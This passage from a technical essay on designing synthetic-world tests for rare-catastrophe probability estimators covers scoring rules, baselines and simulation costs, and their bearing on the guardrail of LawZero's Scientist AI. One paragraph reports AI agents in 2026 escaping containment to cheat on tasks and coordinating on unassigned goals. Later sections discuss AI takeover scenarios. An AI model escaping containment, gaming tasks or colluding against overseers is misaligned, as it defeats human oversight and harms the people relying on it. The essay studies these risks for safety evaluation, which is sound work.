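The tester can remove the luck of individual outcomes because the designer knows the true probability in each world. If that probability is *q*, the expected log score falls short of the best possible by:

KL = *q* ln(*q* ÷ *f*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *f*))

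This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Dai and colleagues use as their main measure of how good a probability is. Its average over the family of worlds is 0.0056 for an answer of 0.0005 and 0.0036 for an answer of 0.0025. The difference of 0.002 per world again adds up to about 20 points over 10,000 worlds.

Even the best possible answer has a divergence of 0.0036, because no estimator can tell which worlds have the hidden route. The tester should therefore compare scores with 0.0036 instead of zero. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a similar limit in *ForecastBench-Sim*. They asked 24 language models to forecast events in simulated worlds and estimated the true probabilities by replaying each world 1,000 times. The replays started from the full state of the simulation, but the models received only a written report, so some of their error may have been unavoidable.

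The log score also needs care near zero, because one catastrophe after a forecast of zero makes the total infinitely bad. Lee and colleagues avoid this by treating any forecast below 0.001 as 0.001. If the true probability were 0.0005, a correct forecast would then get the same score as a forecast of zero.

A floor can even reward the wrong answer. *AlphaBet* (2026), a study of training language models to forecast events, notes that the log score is no longer proper if a floor of 0.001 applies only to the probability of the actual outcome. Answers of zero and 0.0005 both count as 0.001 after a catastrophe, but zero scores slightly better if nothing happens. The tester should set any floor far below the smallest probability in the test, perhaps one in a billion, or use a finite loss such as the one Parulekar and Liu propose.

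### Why the two results should stay separate

Suppose a tester combines 10,000 compositional worlds, each with a true catastrophe probability of 0.0005, with 10,000 worlds from the family above. The expected number of catastrophes is five in the compositional worlds and 25 in the others, or 30 in total. An estimator that outputs 0.0015 for every world also predicts 30, so it looks perfectly calibrated on the combined test. But its estimate is three times the true probability for the compositional worlds and 40 per cent too low for the others.

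Pooling can also hide a failure when one design supplies most of the questions. If 90 compositional answers are 10 per cent too high and ten unseen-step answers are too low by a factor of five, the average absolute error in base-10 logs is about 0.11, which corresponds to a typical error of only 28 per cent.

Lee and colleagues tested models on two sets of questions about FreeCiv, a strategy game. One set had true probabilities between 5 and 95 per cent, and the other had probabilities of 5 per cent or less. Models that did well on one set tended to do badly on the other, with a correlation of −0.70 between the two rankings. The models that did best on rare events gave low probabilities to everything. This shows how a general tendency to answer high or low can help on one kind of question and hurt on another, although the two sets do not correspond to the two designs of catastrophe test.

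### Safe worlds to catch inflated estimates

A tester who cares about hidden dangers might score only the 1,000 worlds that have the hidden route. The best estimate for those worlds is 0.0205, so an estimator could score well by raising every estimate. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes the same problem in public life, where people often evaluate forecasts only after an extreme event occurs. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends checking calibration across all forecasts, including the cases where nothing happened.

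The designer of a catastrophe test can add matched safe worlds, which have the same known chain and the same question but no hidden route. Some should look exactly like the dangerous worlds, as the 9,000 ordinary worlds in the family do. With these worlds in the test, answering as if the hidden route always existed worsens the score.

Other test worlds should be visibly safe, to test whether the estimator can recognise when it does not need a reserve. Suppose the hidden route can only begin in an unfamiliar machine. The designer can copy the town without the machine and tell the estimator that no other route exists there. The right answer is then 0.0005, and an estimator that adds the same reserve everywhere will give an estimate five times too high.

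The table shows how many points of expected log score each answer loses compared with the best single answer for that set of worlds.

| Answer in every world | 1,000 worlds with the hidden route | All 10,000 worlds in the family | 10,000 visibly safe worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 56 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.0025 | 25 | 0 | 12 |
| 0.0205 | 0 | 129 | 183 |

The answer of 0.0205 scores best on the dangerous worlds alone, but by far the worst on the whole family and on the visibly safe worlds. To do well on both of those sets, an estimator has to lower its answer from 0.0025 to 0.0005 when the machine is missing.

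The mix of test worlds also affects the score. If the designer put the hidden route in half the test worlds without telling the estimator, the average probability would rise to 0.0105. Estimates from an estimator that had correctly learned the original rate of one in ten would look four times too low. Lee and colleagues warn more generally that selecting questions by their true probability can penalise good forecasters. A designer who wants a larger share of dangerous worlds can correct for this by weighting the results. In a half-and-half test, each dangerous world would get a weight of 0.2 and each ordinary one a weight of 1.8.

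Language models may inflate small probabilities even without an incentive. In Micropolis, a city simulation, Lee and colleagues asked about rare events with an average probability of 0.015. Every model's forecasts were too high on average, with means from 0.05 to 0.30. Most of the models used their lowest reasoning setting and answered 50 questions at a time, and the size of the bias depended on how the researchers asked. Still, a model with this bias could do well on an unseen-step test without reasoning about unknown causes.

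### Three baselines

A score is hard to interpret without simple rules for comparison. The tester should report at least three:

- **The product of the steps.** In the examples here this is 0.0005. It is the right answer in a compositional holdout, so an estimator can match it but not beat it. In the family of worlds, an estimator has to beat it to show that its reserve helped.
- **The historical rate.** This is how often the catastrophe followed a storm in the training data. The rate is zero for a held-out catastrophe, so the tester needs a correction such as Laplace's rule.
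- **A fixed reserve.** This adds the same amount to the product in every world. The tester should try several amounts, chosen before the test.

The corrected historical rate depends heavily on the length of the record. After 1,000 safe storms, Laplace's rule gives about 0.001, which loses only 8 points over the 10,000 worlds in the family. After a million safe storms it gives about 0.000001 and loses 171 points. The longer record makes the forecast worse because the storms all struck towns where neither route existed.

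If the estimator can train on other worlds from the same generator, it can learn their historical rate, which is about 0.0025. Dai and colleagues note that a forecaster who always gives the overall rate is calibrated but uses no information about the individual case. Calibration alone therefore does not show that an estimator can tell dangerous worlds from safe ones.

Fixed reserves of 0.0002, 0.002 and 0.02 lose about 14, 0 and 129 points in the family, respectively. The 0.002 reserve is perfect only because it matches the generator. When the data contain clues about which worlds are dangerous, a good estimator should beat every fixed reserve.

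A baseline that uses only the information given to the estimator can also show that a better answer was possible. In a simulated epidemic, Lee and colleagues put the numbers from the written report into standard equations for the spread of disease. Only seven of the 24 models forecast infections better than the equations did.

The tester should compare estimators and baselines by the difference in their log scores, not by making them bet against each other. Serafini and colleagues examined a betting score used for earthquake forecasts. In one example, the true probability was 0.001 and each forecast bet against a baseline of 0.005. With 10,000 events, the score had a one-in-three chance of clearly favouring a forecast three times too low, and almost no chance of clearly favouring the correct one.

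### Separating bad learning from bad combining

The answers to the single-step questions let the tester split the final error into two parts:

final answer ÷ truth = (product of own steps ÷ truth) × (final answer ÷ product of own steps)

The first part measures how well the estimator learned the steps, and the second measures how well it combined them. In the hypothetical cases below, the true probability of the chain is 0.0005.

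| Estimator | Product of its own step answers | Final answer | Learning error | Combining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underestimates one step | 0.000125 | 0.000125 | 4 times too low | None |
| Does not combine the steps | 0.0005 | 0.00002 | None | 25 times too low |
| Makes two errors that cancel | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 4 times too high | 4 times too low |

The last estimator gets a perfect final score by luck and would probably fail on a different chain. Opposite errors can also cancel out when the step answers are multiplied, so the tester should check each step separately.

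Andrews and Sarkar (2026) give evidence in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that language models often assign inconsistent probabilities to related events. They asked models to forecast events based on stock returns and calculated the largest profit someone could guarantee by betting against the answers. A guaranteed profit is possible only if the answers contradict one another. In the storm test, only a ruptured tank can poison the water, so an estimator would contradict itself if it put the chance of poisoned water at 0.0005 and the chance of a rupture at 0.0002.

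Andrews and Sarkar found more incoherence when the events had richer logical connections, and irrelevant details could increase it tenfold. Their method does not require knowledge of what happened, so a tester could also use it on real catastrophes.

In an unseen-step holdout, an estimator whose final answer is above the product of the steps may have deliberately added probability for other routes to catastrophe rather than combined the steps incorrectly. The tester can check by asking separately for the probability of a catastrophe through any other route. If the known chain has a probability of 0.0005 and the estimator gives 0.002 for other routes, a total of about 0.0025 is consistent with those figures.

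### How many simulation runs the truth requires

If the designer cannot calculate a probability *p* exactly, simulation can estimate it. The number of runs needed for a relative standard error of *e* is:

*n* = (1 − *p*) ÷ (*p* × *e*²)

Estimating a catastrophe probability of *p* = 0.0005 with a standard error of 10 per cent of the true value takes about 200,000 runs, which would produce around 100 catastrophes. The estimate would then be within 10 per cent of the truth about two-thirds of the time. Raising that to 95 per cent takes about 770,000 runs. For a probability of 0.0205, the same standard error takes only about 4,800 runs.

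The 1,000 replays that Lee and colleagues used would be far too few for the storm chain, because about 61 per cent of the time they would contain no catastrophe. Lee and colleagues note that no events in 1,000 independent replays would show only that the probability is probably below 0.003. Their longest Micropolis replays took about 0.11 seconds each on one processor core, so 200,000 would take about six hours. That is practical for one world, but measuring all 10,000 worlds in the family to the same precision would take about 1.8 billion runs. A designer who has to rely on simulation can compare estimators with far less computation by running each of many worlds once.

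Splitting the chain into stages also saves work. Parulekar and Liu's method estimates the probability of a rare event as a product of the probabilities of more common conditional events. For the storm chain, about 3,300 short simulations of each stage, or 13,200 in total, would give a standard error of roughly 10 per cent. Each stage has to start from conditions that the previous stage produces. If the designer started the second stage with an ordinary power cut, for example, the simulation would miss any pumps that the storm had flooded.

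Exact calculation avoids sampling error. It is practical when the world has few enough discrete states to add up, or when its rules let the designer simplify the sum. Dai and colleagues build their worlds from a finite set of hidden factors and add up the probabilities of all the hidden states that fit a memo. A world with 20 yes-or-no variables has about a million states, which a computer can add up quickly. A detailed weather simulation has far too many, so its designer has to estimate the true probabilities from simulation runs and report the uncertainty along with the scores.

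## Which real catastrophes each design stands in for

Good scores in a synthetic world are useful only if they carry over to real disasters. Each design imitates a different kind of disaster, so the designs differ in how far their scores carry over. In the table, a "new combination" is a full sequence that the estimator never saw in training, although it saw each pair of consecutive steps.

| Design | Kind of real disaster | Example | What a pass supports | What a pass does not support |
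|---|---|---|---|---|
| New combination | Ordinary faults that line up in a rare sequence | Three Mile Island | The estimator can join familiar links into a longer chain | It would notice if distant steps affected each other |
| New pairing | Known hazards that meet for the first time | The tsunami that scientists feared before the Ivy Mike bomb test | It can combine steps it has only seen apart | Real steps stay independent when they meet |
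| Out-of-range step | A known hazard at a new strength | The 2017 fire at the Crosby chemical plant | It extended this step's curve correctly over this range | The curve holds further out, or for other steps |
| New instance of a familiar type | A new member of a known family of hazards | A new strain of influenza | It can learn from similar hazards | It can handle a hazard unlike its relatives |
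| New type with traces | An unrecognised mechanism that gives warnings | Aloha 243 | It raises its estimate when warnings appear | The size of the increase is right |
| New type without traces | An unknown mechanism in a new technology | The yield of Castle Bravo | Its reserve suits the program that made the worlds | Its reserve suits the real world |

The Ivy Mike tsunami never happened, and the other matches are approximate. Aloha would move to the out-of-range row if we treated the sudden joining of cracks as just fast crack growth. Castle Bravo belongs in the last row only if we treat the bomb designers' model as the record.

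### Frequent disasters and severe ones

The usual argument for concentrating on compositional tests is that most disasters recombine known events. Paté-Cornell considers true black swans extremely rare, and if she is right, a test of familiar steps represents most disasters. Downer's work suggests the counterargument that engineers are most likely to hold mistaken beliefs about young technologies, and some young technologies can do far more damage than old ones.

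Both claims could be true. Suppose 95 of every 100 disasters combine familiar steps and kill 100 people each, while the other five require an unknown step and kill 10,000 each. Familiar combinations would account for 95 per cent of the disasters but only 16 per cent of the deaths. Nobody has real figures of this kind, and famous accidents are a poor basis for estimating them because people remember them for being unusual.

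If unknown steps cause most of the deaths, that is a reason to want an answer about them, but not enough reason to hide a step completely in most of the tests. When the training data contain no traces of the step, the score mainly shows whether the estimator's prior resembles the rules of the program that made the worlds, however severe the catastrophe is.

Downer's cases also support a middle option, which is to use out-of-range steps and new types with traces. Boeing had plenty of evidence about the 737, but none of it covered old, badly bonded joints in salty air. These designs represent that situation better than a step with no traces, and the data at least partly determine their answers.

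### Hidden steps that somebody thought of

A critic may object that an unseen-step holdout never contains a real unknown, because whoever wrote the hidden rule knew it. Before Castle Bravo, by contrast, nobody had included the relevant lithium-7 reaction in the yield model.

An estimator's answer can depend only on its data and its prior, and removing town C from the storm test leaves the same data whether or not anyone knows what happened there. The estimator will therefore set the same reserve when the designer knows the danger as when nobody does.

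This reply works for a single hidden step but not for a collection of them. A tester has to judge reserves over many worlds, and the designer can only hide steps in those worlds that they can imagine. A scientist at Los Alamos who had thought of using the lithium-7 reaction as a test question would have corrected the yield model instead. The steps that nobody thinks of could be more or less dangerous on average than the invented ones, and the tester can't tell which from the scores.

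Commenters on *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a LessWrong post about how AI might disempower humanity, distinguish forecasting from exploratory engineering, which explains how something could happen, often under assumptions that almost nobody expects to hold. A handwritten hidden step is much like an exploratory sketch. It can describe a possible danger in convincing detail, but a hundred such steps would not show how common unknown dangers are.

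Language models add a further difficulty. They learned from text by people with imaginations like the test designer's, so a model might do well by guessing what sort of danger a designer would find interesting.

One remedy is to let a program choose the hidden steps, much as Panayiotou and colleagues generate causal worlds at random. If a world has 20 yes-or-no variables, any of which may affect any other, there are 20 × 19 = 380 possible steps with a single cause. A program that switches on each step with probability 0.01 would add an average of 3.8 steps per world. Across many worlds, many of these would be steps that no designer would have picked.

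Random choice removes the preference for steps that are easy to imagine, but only within the variables and types of rule the programmer supplies. The program could produce something like Castle Bravo, because lithium-7 was on the list of ingredients and only its reaction was missing. It could not produce something like AIDS, where the virus itself was missing, unless the programmer included variables that never appear in the estimator's data. The programmer also chose 0.01, which helps determine the right reserve.

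The tester can check how much these choices matter by asking several teams to write generators independently. If one estimator beats another on every generator, the result probably doesn't depend on one team's assumptions, but it does if the ranking keeps changing from generator to generator. Agreement between teams is imperfect evidence, since they may all overlook the same things.

Historical records contain unknowns that no designer invented. For example, a tester could train an estimator only on documents from before March 1954 and ask it how likely Castle Bravo was to exceed its predicted yield by a factor of two. But each historical case has one outcome and no known true probability. Testers would also tend to choose cases where something went wrong, which would favour estimators that always predict the worst.

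### Simulated steps are tidier than real ones

Compositional tests may overstate the estimator's accuracy, because the steps in a real catastrophe often affect each other, as when the storm that cuts the power also floods the backup pumps.

Even occasional interactions matter in a long chain. Suppose each pair of consecutive steps has a 20 per cent chance of interacting in a way the training data do not show. If these chances are independent, a four-step chain has no such interaction 51 per cent of the time, and a ten-step chain only 13 per cent. An estimator that multiplied the step probabilities perfectly would still get most ten-step chains wrong. The gene experiments suggest this concern is realistic.

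A designer can measure the problem by building several versions of the same world, with interactions between steps ranging from absent to frequent. The training data should include other chains with similar interactions, so that a good estimator has a chance to learn when to expect them. The tester can then report how fast the error grows as the steps interact more. A slow increase would be better evidence of real-world ability than a perfect score in the version without interactions.

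A failure in a tidy world is often more informative than a pass, because an estimator that can't combine four clean probabilities is unlikely to do better when the steps interact. Before drawing that conclusion, the tester should use the single-step questions to rule out a simpler explanation, such as confusion over invented names or an unfamiliar format.

For unseen steps, a simulation can instead make the test too hard by leaving out the traces that real dangers often produce. Reports of corroded joints on 737s began 18 years before the Aloha accident, so an estimator with access to them would have had much more evidence than one facing version two of the storm test. A poor score on a step without traces may therefore understate how well the estimator could do with real records.

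### What Scientist AI's safety argument covers

These limits matter for Scientist AI, which would use estimated probabilities of harm to decide what to allow. LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, is developing the system. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes its central component, the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a given statement is true. A guardrail then uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing the Predictor's answer would raise the chance of a harm the designers have specified.

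In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain actions would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance of success at 55 per cent. The guardrail estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the system withholds it.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal argument. It calls a Predictor honest if its answers approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from its prior and training data, so an honest Predictor can be wrong. It also requires that training never reward a Predictor for the consequences of its answers, so that the Predictor has no incentive to develop goals of its own.

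Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. For a probability *p*, the log-odds are ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). The theorem groups possible Predictors by how far they are from the posterior and states:

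Pr(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share within a group. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the limit would be one in a billion. In practice, nobody can calculate either quantity directly. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one group would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not prove it.

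Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users, which requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 errors would be 10^(−20,000). The theorem doesn't assume independence, so this figure only gives a sense of scale.

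The definition of danger uses probabilities from the posterior instead of the real world. If a hazard is not reflected in the prior and the data, a Predictor that also misses it may not count as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not establish whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, says that the argument does not by itself cover one-off honest mistakes.

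The storm town shows how such a mistake could happen. An AI agent proposes to cut the power for repairs. If it does nothing, the chance of poisoned water that day is 0.0001, because a vehicle might hit a tank. A power cut adds 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01 through lost cooling. Suppose the guardrail blocks any action that raises the log-odds of harm by at least 1 (multiplying the odds by about 2.7). If the Predictor accounts for all the steps, it estimates a rise of about 4.6, and the guardrail blocks the power cut.

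In version two, the Predictor has never seen lost cooling rupture a tank. If it gives probability *q* to the dangerous world, where this can happen, it estimates the added risk as 0.01 × *q*. The guardrail then blocks the power cut only if *q* is at least about 0.017. The training data don't affect *q*, so it stays at its prior value. If that value is 0.001, the guardrail would let the agent cut the power even with an honest Predictor, and that Predictor would not count as dangerous under the theorem unless the designers had set a very strict limit. Bengio's earlier harm bound could have blocked the action, because it uses the highest estimate from any sufficiently plausible theory instead of an average.

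### Tests for the assumptions about harm estimates

The accuracy of the harm estimates rests on several further assumptions, most of which a synthetic world could examine.

| Assumption | How a harm estimate could still go wrong | Test that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| At least one candidate causal model is correct | The correct model may start with a tiny probability | New types without traces, from several generators |
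| The data eventually reveal all that observable facts could reveal about causes | Nobody may be able to observe the dangerous conditions | New types with traces, with more data added in stages |
| Every future event shares its mechanism with a past one | The data may not show how that mechanism responds to new inputs | Out-of-range steps, new instances and new pairings |
| With enough computing, the Predictor approaches the posterior on typical questions | It may be badly wrong on rare questions | Compositional holdouts |
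| A guardrail using the exact posterior keeps the total risk within the limit | Many acceptable answers may add up to an unacceptable risk | Long series of decisions in one simulated deployment |

Bengio and colleagues support the first assumption by noting that natural language, mathematics and computer code can together express every known scientific model. They also require the prior to give each candidate model a probability above zero. If the true model started at zero, no amount of evidence could make it believable, but a starting probability above zero may still be too small to trigger the guardrail.

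The assumption of shared mechanisms allows for unseen steps. It requires the same causal law to govern a future event and some past one, as the laws of physics do, and one law could govern both empty and full tanks. The training data in version two cover only how empty tanks respond to lost cooling, so the assumption can hold while the Predictor has no basis for predicting what a full tank will do. LawZero expects the causal mechanisms behind the Predictor's answers to generalise to new situations, and a test with new inputs would show when they do.

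Compositional holdouts can test whether the Predictor works out what its data imply. In version one, the posterior approaches the true probability as the data grow, if the prior favours independent steps that work the same way in every town. The designer can therefore tell a failure of calculation from a lack of evidence. In version two, the tester should compare the Predictor with both the posterior and the truth, since the posterior may be far from the truth.

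The assumption is that the ordinary difference between the Predictor's probabilities and the posterior's shrinks towards zero with unlimited training. After finite training, a Predictor within 0.001 of the posterior on every question could still give zero probability to a catastrophe whose posterior probability is 0.0005. The guardrail is much more sensitive to such errors because it uses log-odds.

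Bengio and colleagues impose a minimum probability to keep the log-odds finite. Like a floor on log scores, this minimum needs to be well below the smallest risk that matters, and the test should include risks near it.

Small risks can also accumulate over many answers. If each answer raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and these increases added up, 50 answers would multiply the odds by about 150, even though no single answer came close to the guardrail's threshold of 1. Bengio and colleagues accept that the risk over a whole deployment needs its own check or assumption. A single question about a held-out chain would not provide that check.

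Held-out tests therefore address mistakes that the theorem leaves out, but they don't measure *C* or *R* and can't replace other safeguards. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the Predictor with independent verification and operational controls. In the storm town, an automatic pressure valve on the tank could prevent a rupture that the Predictor had never considered.

### Would an AI catastrophe need an unseen step?

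A test for an AI guardrail should resemble the catastrophes that AI might cause, but researchers disagree about what those would look like. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive catastrophes, in which extremely powerful AI causes an abrupt disaster, from accumulative ones, in which smaller harms such as misinformation, surveillance and cyberattacks weaken institutions until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse.

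The accumulative view favours familiar steps, and recent events partly support it. During 2026, AI agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated on goals that nobody had given them. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio suggests that known features of training may explain this behaviour, mainly imitation of human text and rewards for achieving goals. In an open letter the following month, Bengio (2026) wrote that AI researchers had predicted most of the recent harms years or decades earlier. A commenter on *Stuxnet, not Skynet* similarly wrote that the conquistadors did nothing "magical" to defeat the Aztecs.

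An accumulative catastrophe would still be a hard case for an estimator. Kasirzadeh describes feedback between failing systems, so the steps would not be independent. For example, a financial shock might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing collapse when institutions are strong and a 1 in 10 chance after years of erosion. Records from the strong years would not reveal the second figure. Correctly predicting that a kind of harm will occur also does not establish how often it will occur, which the estimate requires.

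Other writers expect something more novel. *Resources for Chapter 6*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses technologies that an advanced AI might develop. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* calls superintelligence and advanced technology the "standard" argument for how AI could win, but starts from the less exotic premise that AI systems with human-like research and planning abilities coordinate against humanity. A technology that nobody has invented could require a causal step absent from every existing record.

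An invention need not involve an unknown rule. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the same book's website, points out that people know all the rules of chess but cannot work out all their consequences, so the chess program Stockfish 17 can surprise them using only those rules. An AI's invention might likewise follow from known physics. Predicting it would then be a compositional problem in principle, but one that needed more computing than any estimator had. Extra computing might therefore help, but extra records would not help much.

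The chess example also shows that an estimator may not need to know the chain. People who can't predict Stockfish's moves can still predict that it will beat them, because they know that stronger players usually win. Forecasting a conflict between humanity and a superintelligent AI this way is less secure, because it extends the rule well beyond the cases where it has been observed, and because the world has no fixed board or agreed rules. But the forecast still doesn't depend on identifying a particular weapon or plan.

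The incidents so far look more like known forces acting at greater strength than a wholly new mechanism. Bengio expects such behaviour could become more severe as AI grows more capable, unless developers change how they train it. Out-of-range steps and interacting combinations are therefore the best-supported choices for testing an AI guardrail. The incidents are only weak evidence against a catastrophe involving an unseen step, because we may learn little from weaker systems about what a much more capable one could invent.

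### Choosing a mix of tests

The tester should first identify the decision that the results will inform. Comparing the reasoning of two research systems requires different tests from deciding whether a guardrail can control an AI agent.

| Purpose | Main tests | Additional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Compare how well estimators combine evidence | New combinations and new pairings | The same chains with interactions |
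| Approve a forecasting tool for an established industry | New pairings with interactions, and out-of-range steps | New instances of familiar hazards |
| Approve a guardrail for AI or another new technology | Out-of-range steps, interacting combinations and new types with traces | New types without traces, and long series of decisions |
| Study how estimators set reserves | New types without traces, from several generators | Visibly safe worlds |

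For an approval decision, the tester should set a minimum score for each design before seeing any results. A guardrail that recognizes dangerous combinations of familiar steps but fails to respond to warnings of a new danger should not pass just because its average score is high. The tests should also include enough safe actions to reveal a guardrail that blocks nearly everything.

The minimum standard for a new type without traces should be used more narrowly. A guardrail that always gives zero should fail, because it makes no allowance for missing causes. But a good score shows only that the guardrail's reserve suited the chosen generators, so the developer should not remove physical safeguards or human checks because of it.

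The designs also need different numbers of worlds. One synthetic world can supply many compositional questions if it contains many separate chains. An unseen-step test needs many worlds, because a single rule may determine the answer to every question in one world. If one world in ten has a hidden route to catastrophe, a sample of 20 worlds will include none of these worlds about 12 per cent of the time. With 100 worlds, this happens in only about one sample in 38,000.
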